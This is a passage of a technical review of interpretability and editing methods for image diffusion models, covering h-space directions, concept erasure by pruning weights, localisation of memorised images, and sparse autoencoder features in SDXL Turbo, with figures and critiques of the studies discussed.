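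The first part rewards a change in the picture that runs parallel to the change in the words. The second discourages any other change.

Optimising a separate shift for every step took many iterations and careful tuning, so the group trained a small network of two 1×1 convolutions that computes $\Delta h_t$ from the bottleneck activations and the timestep. Training it for one attribute took 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, with the diffusion model frozen.

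The shift applies only during an editing interval, which runs from pure noise until roughly when the clean prediction has nearly all the visible attributes of the original image. The group defines that point as an LPIPS distance of 0.33. For a smile, the interval ends at timestep 513, counting down from 1,000. It runs longer when the source and target descriptions are further apart, ending at 446 for a Pixar style and 321 for a Frida Kahlo self-portrait. Ordinary denoising follows, with some random noise added near the end to sharpen the picture.

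The group trained with 40 steps but generated with 1,000, so they multiplied each shift by 40/1,000. Asyrp needs this correction because the effect of its shifts grows with the number of steps. In the example above, shifting only the clean prediction would move the image by about −7.1 over ten steps of 0.01, but by only −0.775 in one step of 0.10. A constant shift in both terms would move the image by the same total in either case.

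### Does h-space behave like a latent space?

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has the properties that made GAN editing convenient:

- The same shift has the same effect on different images.
- A larger shift gives a stronger effect, and a negative one reverses it, although training never used negative shifts.
- Adding two shifts produces both changes.
- Shifts don't degrade the image.
- Roughly the same shift works at every step.

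Most of the evidence is example images. For the last property, the group averaged the shifts over 20 images and all editing steps. This single average shift gave nearly the same smiles as the step-by-step version, but it worked less well for changes outside the training data, such as the Pixar style. Each step's own shift also differed more from the average as generation went on.

Faces are an easy case because the eyes and mouth are in about the same place in every photograph. Asyrp also worked with a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, but the researchers found different latents for a single orange, many oranges and a cut orange. They had to gather similar images before they could learn a direction. The "same effect on all images" therefore depends partly on the faces being aligned.

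The group also asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each attribute. These are the percentages who chose Asyrp:

| Images | Better quality | More natural change | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces made smiling or sad | 98.36 | 88.13 | 94.92 |
| Faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals | 71.56 | 59.84 | 63.13 |
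| Churches | 73.19 | 71.81 | 76.81 |

The top row probably makes Asyrp look better than it is. DiffusionCLIP's developers hadn't released models for smiling or sad faces, so Kwon's group trained those DiffusionCLIP models itself. The other two rows use official models. On an automatic measure of how well an edit keeps the layout of the face, DiffusionCLIP did better for every face attribute tested. For the Pixar style, it scored 89.9% and Asyrp scored 76.5%. Kwon and colleagues argue that some edits should change the layout. The study compares the quality of two editing tools and doesn't test whether h-space is linear or additive.

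### Editing both terms anyway

Haas and colleagues added their shifts to the bottleneck in the ordinary way, so that both terms changed, and the edits worked. They found that Asyrp amplifies an edit, and that rescaling the shift gives very similar results without the second run of the network. They compared the results by eye, but the similarity agrees with the arithmetic for a consistent shift. Most of their runs also used the full random term, which makes the second coefficient smaller. As a result, the movement through both terms from 0.50 to 0.51 is −0.028, twice the deterministic figure.

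Classifier-free guidance is a more familiar counterexample. Its shift normally enters both terms, so raising the guidance scale would have almost no effect if such shifts cancelled over a whole run.

In *CFG++*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024) changed guidance in the same way that Asyrp changes editing. They put the guided estimate into the clean prediction and the unguided one into the second term. They also showed that ordinary guidance can reproduce this exactly if its scale varies from step to step. At full CFG++ strength, the required scale is the ratio of the second and last columns in the first table, about 50 for the small step and 5.5 for the large one. When they matched images from the two methods, full strength corresponded to an ordinary scale of about 12.5 with 50 steps, and about 5 with 20 steps and a different sampler. The lower value fits the expectation that larger steps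 cancel less.

*Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the two forms of guidance as one operation with different strengths at different noise levels. This schedule of strengths makes some difference. On the text-to-image model SDXL with 50 network evaluations, CFG++ raised a learned score of human preference from 59.02 to 65.21 on one set of prompts.

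Asyrp is likewise best understood as amplifying an edit by an amount that varies over the run. This equivalence is only approximate for h-space, because doubling a bottleneck shift doesn't exactly double the change in the noise estimate. Still, a study using Asyrp will tend to report larger effects than one that makes the same intervention in an ordinary sampler, so comparing causal effects across papers requires checking which update each one used.

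### Finding directions without text

Asyrp requires the user to name the change in advance. Haas and colleagues instead looked for directions that are already prominent in the activations of a model trained on celebrity faces. They generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) separately at each step. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first components from all the steps formed one editing direction, the second components formed another, and so on.

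Some of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length barely altered the face, and larger random shifts ruined it. So the leading components differ from random directions, at least for faces. In models trained on churches and bedrooms, the components had effects that were harder to describe.

PCA gave mostly global changes. For local ones, such as closing the eyes, the group used the Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to the bottleneck:

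$$J_t = \frac{\partial \hat\epsilon_t}{\partial h_t}$$

This matrix describes how a small change in each bottleneck value alters each number in the output. Among small bottleneck changes of a given length, the one along the matrix's leading right singular vector alters the output most. For a 256×256 colour image and a bottleneck of 512 channels on an 8×8 grid, the matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries. The group found its leading vectors without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by $J_t$ and its transpose. Masking the output to one region, such as the mouth, gave directions that mainly changed that region. A direction computed from one face at one step also worked at all the other steps and on other faces.

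Labels make it simpler to find an editing direction. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to pick generated faces with and without an attribute, then subtracted the average activations of the faces without it from those of the faces with it. In h-space, a few examples were enough to find a direction for smiling, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200.

These directions mix attributes that occur together in the training photographs. The "glasses" direction changed CLIP's age score by 0.68 and its glasses score by only 0.32. The group removed the overlap by projection, subtracting from one direction $v_1$ the part that lies along another, $v_2$:

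$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

Cleaning the glasses direction reduced its effect on age to 0.13 and raised its effect on glasses to 0.38. However, its effect on CLIP's score for wearing a hat also rose, from 0.14 to 0.36, so the cleaned direction changed the hat score nearly as much as the glasses score.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from GANs that learns a set of directions at once. One network shifts the bottleneck along a randomly chosen direction, and a second predicts the direction and size of the shift from the images before and after. Directions that are easy to tell apart tend to be interpretable. In a GAN, the known distribution of the random vectors helps keep shifted images realistic. The distribution of h-space is unknown,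 and early versions of the method on handwritten digits turned every image into the same meaningless pattern. Zhang and colleagues had to add a discriminator to prevent this, and they had to pass the training signal back through one denoising step at a time to save memory.

### Moving the noisy image once

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used h-space as a measuring device and edited the noisy image $x_t$ itself. Ordinary distance between two noisy images says little about their content, because most of it is noise. Park and colleagues measure a small change $v$ in $x_t$ by how far it moves the bottleneck:

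$$\|v\|^2_{\text{pb}} = v^{T} J^{T} J\, v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Geometers call this a pullback metric because it carries distances in one space back to another. The unit directions that are longest under this metric are the leading right singular vectors of $J$. Haas and colleagues looked for the changes to the bottleneck that most alter the output, while Park and colleagues looked for the changes to the input that most alter the bottleneck.

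To edit an image, the group moves $x_t$ along such a direction at a single step, then continues generation normally. On models trained without text, an edit at the very start changed broad attributes such as age or species, while an edit at 60% of the noise schedule changed details such as nose colour or facial expression.

Their measurements also test how well directions transfer between images and timesteps. Directions taken from one image worked on others at the first step but poorly at the 60% point, where the leading directions of different images had become less similar. Across timesteps, the leading directions stayed similar in models trained on celebrity faces or flowers but not in one trained on ImageNet. This supports the rough consistency that Kwon and colleagues reported, but only for simple, uniform datasets.

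The directions were less orderly in text-to-image models. In Stable Diffusion, some caused abrupt changes rather than gradual ones. The strongest directions also depended on the prompt, whereas a GAN's latent space is the same before every edit. With the prompt "lion", for example, all the strongest directions made the picture more like a lion.

### What the bottleneck leaves out

Haas and colleagues showed that h-space, unlike a GAN's random vector, doesn't specify the whole image. They generated two faces, then regenerated each from its original starting noise and random draws, but with the other's bottleneck activations at every step. This swapped gender and other high-level attributes between the faces, but each picture kept its background. The rest of the picture reaches the output through the skip connections.

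H-space is also not especially compact. In the face model, the bottleneck has 32,768 values at each step, a sixth as many as the image. Over 50 steps, that makes 1.6 million values, about eight times as many as the image, but even all of these values together don't determine the image.

The bottleneck matters even less in Stable Diffusion 2. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano et al., 2025) swapped activations between two images with different prompts and found that changing the bottleneck had an almost imperceptible effect. Skip connections from the encoder's third block carried most of the layout. Copying them from a picture of an elephant into one of a zebra produced an elephant's silhouette with a zebra's stripes in the savannah. The prompt may explain part of the difference from the face models, because it enters Stable Diffusion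 again through cross-attention after the bottleneck.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Tinaz and colleagues, who moved objects by adding features at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two results are compatible if the size of the intervention matters. A swap replaces one ordinary set of activations with another, whereas Tinaz and colleagues multiplied their feature directions by 4,000 in the early stage. A large change at the bottleneck can evidently control something that ordinary variation there doesn't. The swap is the more relevant test of what a unit normally does, although it replaces the whole layer at once and was judged from example images.

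### h-space since 2025, and models without a bottleneck

Researchers still use h-space, including to train sparse autoencoders, but only on older U-Nets. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the Asyrp update to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to learn a painter's overall style. They trained a small network like Kwon's on 500 to 1,800 works per painter, always with the prompt "A painting", and replaced the CLIP loss with the standard noise-prediction loss. The learned shift moves a photograph towards the style of the whole collection.

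For all three painters tested, it gave more varied pictures than the four comparison methods. Textual Inversion, which instead learns a new word for the painter, scored better on closeness to the real paintings. Kwon and colleagues had reported that Asyrp seldom changed an image's overall style, so that limit seems to come at least partly from how they trained the shift.

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, and Park and colleagues left open whether any transformer layer could serve the same purpose. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) avoids choosing a layer. It measures changes in the noisy image by their effect on the score function, which is the noise estimate up to a scale factor, rather than on h-space.

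Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, use the clean prediction. They take the Jacobian of $\hat{x}_0$ with respect to $x_t$ and move the noisy image along one of its leading right singular vectors $v_i$. If the prediction responds linearly, then

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t + \lambda v_i) \approx \hat{x}_0(x_t) + \lambda\,\sigma_i u_i$$

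where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value and $u_i$ the resulting change in the picture. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the change. To edit only the hair, say, they compute one Jacobian for the hair and another for everything else, and remove from the hair direction any part that would alter the rest. The edit happens at a single step and needs no training.

The method depends on two properties, which Chen and colleagues measured in U-Nets and in U-ViT, a diffusion transformer. Over a middle range of noise levels, the rank of the Jacobian was less than a tenth of the number of dimensions, so few directions affect the prediction much. The prediction also stayed close to linear for fairly large moves. The low rank, and perhaps the linearity, failed near pure noise and near the clean image.

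These directions replace h-space for editing, but they belong to the noisy image and not to any layer, so they can add a smile without showing which part of the transformer produces it. The evidence is also weaker for transformers than for U-Nets, because the text-to-image models that Chen and colleagues edited (Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF and Latent Consistency Models) all use U-Nets.

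## Can a concept be removed by switching off neurons?

Since 2023, several groups have tried switching off parts of a diffusion model to find which parts produce a particular concept, as Bau's group did with GANs. Most wanted a model that could no longer imitate an artist, produce nudity or copy a photograph from its training data.

These studies usually call the parts they switch off "neurons", but the word often means a single weight rather than a unit, i.e. a channel of activations. Take a layer that computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs:

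$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,h_j$$

Ablating input unit $j$ sets $h_j$ to zero, which removes its term from every output. Zeroing the weight $W_{ij}$ removes the term only from output $i$. In a layer with 1,280 outputs, ablating one unit is equivalent to zeroing 1,280 weights. A weight also has no activation map to compare with an object mask, so researchers can't label it by IoU.

### Pruning a style out of the weights

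Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, worked on the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its U-Net has 16 of them, and each processes one image position at a time. A first weight matrix produces hidden activations $h$, and a second matrix $W$ combines these into the layer's output. The method zeroes entries of the second matrix:

1. Run the model on two sets of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", starting from the same noise.
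2. At each denoising step, score every weight by its size times the norm of the input it multiplies, $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|_2$. The norm covers all prompts in the set and all image positions.
3. In each row of the matrix, which holds the weights feeding one output, keep the top $k$% of scores for the concept prompts. The group used 2% for styles and objects and 1% for nudity.
4. Of these, keep only the weights that score higher with the concept than without it. They form the mask for that step.
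5. Merge the masks from about the first 10 of 50 steps, counting a weight if it appears in any of them, and set those weights to zero permanently.

Chavhan and colleagues take the score from Wanda, a method that shrinks language models by deleting the lowest-scoring weights, but they delete the highest-scoring weights instead.

The comparison in the fourth step effectively tests hidden units, because the same $|W_{ij}|$ appears in both scores and cancels. The result depends only on whether hidden unit $j$ is more active with the concept than without it. The size of the weight matters only for the ranking in the third step. The method therefore picks out hidden units that respond to Van Gogh prompts, but it never labels them or switches off a whole unit.

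The merging rule treats a weight that stood out at one step the same as one that stood out at all ten. Chavhan and colleagues found that masks from the first ten steps were usually enough, and suggested that the model generates styles and objects early. This is weak evidence about timing because the weights stay at zero for all 50 steps. Restoring the weights after the tenth step would be a better test.

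The group reports that the selected weights make up less than 3% of the second matrices and about 0.12% of the whole model. The 3% figure applies to the masks for single steps, so the merged mask may cover more.

To test style removal, the group used 50 prompts for each of five artists. In 94% of cases, CLIP rated the pruned model's image a worse match for its prompt than the original model's image. The best of four other erasure methods reached 82.4%. This is a lenient measure because any damage to the picture would also lower the match. On ordinary captions, the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 14.5 to 16.9, a modest loss of quality. The original model produced nudity for 796 of 4,703 test prompts, and the pruned model did so for 47.

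The researchers also reversed the comparison in the fourth step and zeroed the weights that scored higher without the concept. In the example images, the objects vanished and Van Gogh's style remained. This suggests that the comparison selects something specific to the style, although the evidence is limited to examples.

### What else disappears?

The most informative results concern objects, because another group repeated the test. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan compared ConceptPrune with their own method, CAD-Erase, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both groups removed ten classes one at a time, including parachutes and churches, and asked an image classifier whether it still recognised them. These are the average accuracies (%):

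| Weights zeroed | Tested by | Removed class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nguyen and colleagues | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ConceptPrune | Chavhan and colleagues | 1.8 | 80.4 |
| ConceptPrune | Nguyen and colleagues | 13.3 | 66.0 |
| CAD-Erase | Nguyen and colleagues | 1.8 | 71.2 |

In the retest, the classifier still recognised golf balls, parachutes and gas pumps in 29% to 37% of images after ConceptPrune had supposedly removed them. It also recognised the other classes less often. These results call for some caution because the retesters were promoting a rival method. But the original figures for the other classes also look odd. They reach 98.6% after the removal of one class, whereas the unedited model scored only 76% to 86% in the retest. The two groups probably measured those classes differently.

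Both groups found that related concepts disappear together. When Chavhan and colleagues removed the English springer, a few similar dog breeds disappeared too. Removing Rembrandt's style with CAD-Erase could affect Caravaggio's, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some weights contribute to many concepts.

This becomes a serious problem when someone wants to remove several concepts at once. The simplest approach is to zero every weight selected for any of them, but Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, found that this badly degrades the images. Some weights responded to most or all of the concepts, evidently because they help form images in general. Deng and colleagues therefore keep any weight selected for more than a set fraction of the concepts.

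They also replaced ConceptPrune's merging rule. They score each weight over all 50 steps, giving equal importance to its average response and to the share of steps at which it stands out, so a brief spike counts for less. With these changes, they removed up to ten object classes at once while zeroing less than 0.3% of the weights.

### Weights whose removal adds a concept

Zeroing weights can also make something appear. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. They started with a loss $L$ that is low when the model reconstructs the subject well and still draws other cats normally. If we shrink a weight $\theta$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes approximately

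$$L\big((1-\varepsilon)\theta\big) \approx L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Shrinking the weight therefore helps the model draw the cat when $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. The formula holds only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is a large one, so the group recomputes the quantity several times as the weights shrink, adds up the results, and selects weights whose total exceeds a threshold. The group searches only the weights that produce keys and values in the attention layers.

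Liu and colleagues call the selected weights "concept neurons" for the cat. Shutting them off makes the cat appear when the prompt contains its identifier, whereas switching off tree units in the work by Bau's group made trees disappear. For one subject, shutting off about 1.3% of the attention weights was enough. The resulting images resembled the photographs about as closely as images from DreamBooth, which retrains the whole model (0.725 against 0.731 in CLIP similarity).

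Zeroing the weights selected for a cat together with those selected for a wooden pot lets the model draw both in one picture. After a further round of selection, the method handled four subjects by zeroing about 7% of the attention weights. In one layer, the cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their selected weights, which the group takes as a sign that the model separates concepts well. But sparse selections should overlap little anyway. Two random selections, each covering 1.3% of the weights, would share only about 1%.

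Choosing which weights to zero is a crude form of training in which the photographs guide a binary choice for each weight, so these results don't show that the model already had neurons for this cat. Liu and colleagues found that optimising the same weights at full precision gave similar pictures to zeroing them. This makes sense if the method mainly teaches the model a new subject efficiently.

Nguyen and colleagues obtained a similar effect with ordinary objects. They multiply each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting it to zero. CAD-Erase removes the weights that contribute most to the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept. CAD-Amplify uses the training loss on five photographs of a class and removes weights that increase the loss, which is essentially the Cones criterion. CAD-Amplify raised the classifier's accuracy on chain saws from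 69% to 98% and on cassette players from 7% to 28%.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some weights suppress concepts. That is possible, but the selection again relied on the photographs, so the model may have learned a little from them.

### Tracing memorised images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training photograph almost exactly. Ablation is easier to evaluate on a memorised image than on "Van Gogh's style" because it's easy to tell whether the model has copied the image.

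*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) searched for the neurons responsible for memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It defines a neuron as one output channel of a value layer in cross-attention. Value layers take only the prompt as input, so each neuron has one activation per word instead of one per image position. These activations are the same at every denoising step, so they can be measured at any step. Switching a neuron off is equivalent to zeroing the row of weights that computes it.

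The group first needed a quick test for copying. With a memorised prompt, the model heads towards the same picture whatever the starting noise, so its very first noise predictions are unusually similar across different starts. NeMo then searches in two stages:

- It switches off neurons whose activation for the memorised prompt is far outside the normal range, beginning with those more than five standard deviations from the mean. If copying continues, it lowers the cut-off and adds the most active neurons in each layer.
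- It switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time. If copying doesn't return, the neuron leaves the list.

For exact copies, the median list had four neurons, and for 28 prompts one neuron was enough. Switching off the listed neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The effect therefore depended on which neurons were switched off, as in the GAN experiment with defect units. Partial copies, in which only the composition or an object recurs, needed a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of them needed 50 or more.

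Some neurons helped copy more than one image. One helped copy many pictures of people and another helped copy podcast covers, and together these two accounted for 17% of the exact copies. Even so, switching off up to 750 of the listed neurons hardly changed image quality on ordinary prompts.

Four neurons can't contain a photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. The search makes the list of neurons look more definite than it is. Suppose that switching off either neuron A or neuron B is enough to stop the copying. With both off, the search switches A back on, and the copying doesn't return, so it drops A from the list. Switching B back on as well would restore the copying, so the search keeps B, although B is no more important than A.

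*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) identified very similar sets of weights in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for different groups of memorised prompts. If the same weights are involved whichever photographs the model copies, they probably don't hold the content of any one photograph.

A year later, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), a group that included all five members of the NeMo team, argued in *Finding DoRI* against the idea that memorisation is local. They found that pruning mostly conceals memorised images. After pruning with NeMo or with the Wanda score, the original captions no longer produced most of the copies, but the images could still be recovered from the model. The same was true of Stable Diffusion 2.0.

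They also found that the model can produce the same memorised image from very different activations. These activations differed about as much as those for unrelated memorised images, and the pruning methods selected different weights for each. A search based on one caption can therefore find only one of the ways the model can produce an image.

When the group removed 10% of the weights with the Wanda score instead of 1%, the memorised images disappeared, but the model became much worse at generating pictures in general. Fine-tuning all the weights removed nearly every memorised image without lowering image quality. This undermines the claim that a handful of neurons stores the images, though it doesn't prove that every weight helps to store them.

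### Why removal doesn't locate a concept

A model might store the concept "parachute" more compactly than it stores a particular memorised photograph, but the same problem applies to both. If zeroing some weights stops a model from drawing parachutes, that doesn't show that those weights store the concept. They may hold what the model knows about a parachute's shape, but they may also just pass the word "parachute" to the layers that hold that knowledge, or removing them may disrupt later layers that rely on their usual output.

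Other weights may be just as important. In the retest by Nguyen and colleagues, ConceptPrune changed only feed-forward weights and lowered recognition of the removed class to 13%. UCE, which uses a formula to rewrite only cross-attention weights, lowered it to about 3%. The two methods change different weights, so if successful removal showed where a concept was stored, the model would have to store the same concept in two places.

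Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless defend localisation. They hypothesise that a small set of weights represents a concept, and that removing those weights leaves other concepts unaffected. CAD-Erase supports the first claim only in that a small set is enough to cause the disruption. The second claim holds only roughly, since accuracy on the other classes fell from 78% to 71%.

A model may also stop producing a concept that it still encodes. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, including Bau, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that make the concept itself unlikely. The paper tests seven erasure methods, though not ConceptPrune. All seven seemed to work with ordinary prompts, but in further tests the concept returned much more readily for some methods than for others. The three that best resisted one of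 these tests also did the most damage, with accuracy on unrelated concepts of 52% to 60%, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four.

*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024) defines a neuron as one channel of a layer at one denoising step, with a full activation map. This is the closest equivalent to a GAN unit in this literature. Yang et al. compare each channel's activation in the original model with its activation in a model fine-tuned to avoid the concept, and label the five channels that change most in each layer. These channels became less active after fine-tuning, but could become active again if the concept returned.

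Yang and colleagues then learned a mask over individual weights instead of switching the channels off. They argue that one channel may serve several concepts, and that some may control general properties such as colour or material. As a result, the study with the most GAN-like units lacks the ablation that would have tested them.

The four definitions differ enough that results about one kind of "neuron" can't be assumed to hold for another:

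| Study | What a "neuron" is | How the group finds it | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cones* | One weight in an attention layer | Gradient of a loss on photographs | Adds a subject |
| Chavhan and colleagues | One weight in a feed-forward layer | Weight size times input norm | Removes a style or object |
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | One output of a cross-attention value layer | Unusual activation, then trial and error | Stops copying from the usual caption |
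| Yang and colleagues | One channel at one layer and step | Change in activation after fine-tuning | Not tested |

The phrase "concept neuron" has no fixed meaning. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) uses it for a cross-attention weight when the CLIP match between prompt and image is sensitive to that weight. This definition doesn't specify whether changing the weight would add or remove the concept.

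Most of this evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) extends the approach to FLUX, a rectified-flow transformer, by learning which neurons to mask. It masks neurons rather than individual weights because a model this large has too many weights to train a mask value for each. Some newer transformers process text and images with the same weights throughout. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), earlier erasure methods typically ruin the images these models generate completely if applied unchanged.

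*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that single neurons mix too many concepts for precise removal, so it uses the features of a sparse autoencoder instead.

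## Are learned sparse features better units than neurons?

Switching off a unit is informative only if the unit does roughly one job. If a channel helps draw both manes and grass, ablating it damages both. Since 2024, researchers have looked for more specialized units in the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a layer's activations with a larger set of learned directions. In direct tests, features have mostly been more specific than neurons and have disturbed the rest of the picture less, but they haven't consistently beaten simpler ways of finding a direction.

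### Why a channel may serve several concepts

A network can represent a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across all the channels, instead of giving it a channel of its own. A layer with $d$ channels has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that guarantees at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ directions of length 1 in which no two have a dot product above $\varepsilon$. With 1,280 channels and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this bound is about 1.8 million directions.

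Researchers call this way of storing more concepts than channels "superposition". The directions interfere with each other, but only slightly if few concepts are present at once. Superposition makes single channels harder to study. Suppose two channels represent a horse as (1, 0), grass as (−0.5, 0.87) and a sofa as (−0.5, −0.87). Grass has a clear direction, but neither channel represents only grass. Zeroing the second channel leaves the horse intact but turns grass and sofa into the same vector, (−0.5, 0).

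### Replacing channels with a dictionary

An SAE tries to recover such directions without labels. It takes the activation vector $h$ at one image position, encodes it as a list $s$ of feature activations, and decodes that list into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho\, f_\rho$$

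TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so at most $k$ features are active at a position. Each $f_\rho$ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix and gives the direction of one feature. Surkov and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together to minimise

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|h - \hat h_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $\hat h_{\text{aux}}$ is a reconstruction that uses only "dead" features, which have not been active for the last 10 million training examples. This term helps bring them back into use. Some other SAEs penalize the total size of $s$ instead of using TopK.

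### A diffusion model that runs once

Surkov's group, which includes Bau, trained its SAEs on one-step generations from SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the text-to-image model SDXL that makes an image in one to four denoising steps. Using one step restores most of the conditions of GAN dissection. Each feature has one value per image position, there is only one picture to compare it with, and no later step processes the altered output. SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so there is no second pass. The main remaining difference from a GAN is that the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the edited block.

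The U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. The group removed each in turn, looked at the resulting images, and chose the four blocks that mattered most. They trained a separate SAE on each block's update, which is its output minus its input, because the update isolates what that block contributes. Images from 1.5 million captions supplied 384 million training vectors per block. Each vector has 1,280 numbers, and each SAE has 5,120 features.

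The features suggested that the blocks have different roles. To see how local their effects were, the group pushed features strongly negative and compared how much the pixels changed inside and outside the area where each feature had been active:

| Block | Apparent role | Change inside the active area, relative to outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck (down.2.1) | Composition | 1.3 times |
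| Bottleneck (mid.0) | Unclear, with subtle effects | 2.1 times |
| First after the bottleneck (up.0.0) | Local detail | 2.7 times |
| Second after the bottleneck (up.0.1) | Colour, texture and style | 4.7 times |

The subtle effects at the bottleneck fit the swaps by Schaerf's group in Stable Diffusion 2, which barely changed the picture.

### Painting with features

Surkov and colleagues built an app, SAEPaint, that works much like the GAN painting app. The user chooses a feature and draws a mask $M$, which is 1 under the brush and 0 elsewhere. The app then adds the feature's direction to the block's update $\Delta D$ at the masked positions $(i,j)$, with a strength $\alpha$:

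$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha\, M_{ij}\, f_\rho$$

For example, painting a "tiger texture" feature over a pirate's face covers the face in tiger fur. EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, has a public demo with more than 20,000 features.

The group describes these interventions as similar to those in GAN dissection, but a GAN brush sets 20 units to fixed values, whereas this brush adds one direction to whatever is already there. The difference is larger for erasing, because a GAN unit is off at zero, while subtracting a direction has no natural stopping point. In some examples, the group adds −6 times a feature's own activation. Adding −1 times the activation would cancel the feature, so −6 leaves it five times as strong in the opposite direction. If an object then disappears, the feature can evidently suppress it, but we don't learn what would happen if the feature were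 merely absent.

### From one step to many

Without retraining, the dictionaries also explained most of the variance in the activations of SDXL Turbo over four steps and of ordinary SDXL over 20. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little between steps. These results show that the same dictionary can still describe the activations, but not that each feature keeps its effect. In ordinary SDXL, the evidence that features keep their effects is a collection of example images.

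Ordinary SDXL also uses guidance, which runs the model both with and without the prompt, so a feature's effect depends on which run it is added to. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger feature to both runs, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the usual strength. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the other run worked best.

Guidance amplifies a feature for the same reason it amplifies an ablation. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a shift of $\delta$ in the prompted run alone becomes $7.5\,\delta$, and also subtracting the feature from the other run raises this to $14\,\delta$. Doubling the strength in both runs gives only $2\delta$. A researcher who edited both runs could wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

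### Are features more specific than neurons?

Surkov and colleagues first tested whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. For each feature, they sampled ten images from the top 5% that activated it and averaged the CLIP similarity between pairs. Features averaged 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, and neurons averaged 0.65 to 0.67. Random images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. Features scored higher than neurons in every block, but only slightly higher at the bottleneck (0.70 against 0.67).

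Their second test, RIEBench, measures whether features can carry a visual change from one image to another. Each case has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the animals. The group then ranks each feature by how much more of the total activation it accounts for in the pig than in the bunny:

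$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

They regenerate the bunny while adding the highest-ranked features and subtracting the lowest-ranked ones. A good set of units should bring the result close to the pig prompt (measured by CLIP) while changing the original picture little (measured by LPIPS).

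After the group discarded cases where an image or a mask was wrong, 296 remained, in nine categories such as changing an object, a pose or a colour. For the same amount of change to the picture, editing SAE features matched the new prompt more closely than editing neurons did in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, because the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. The results are curves over many edit strengths and numbers of features, so there is no single figure for the size of the advantage.

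RIEBench doesn't quite compare features with GAN-style units, because the neurons it uses are the 51,200 hidden ones in each block's ten feed-forward layers, not the 1,280 channels of the block's update. It also runs SDXL Turbo for four steps, rather than a GAN's single pass, so later steps can respond to an edit.

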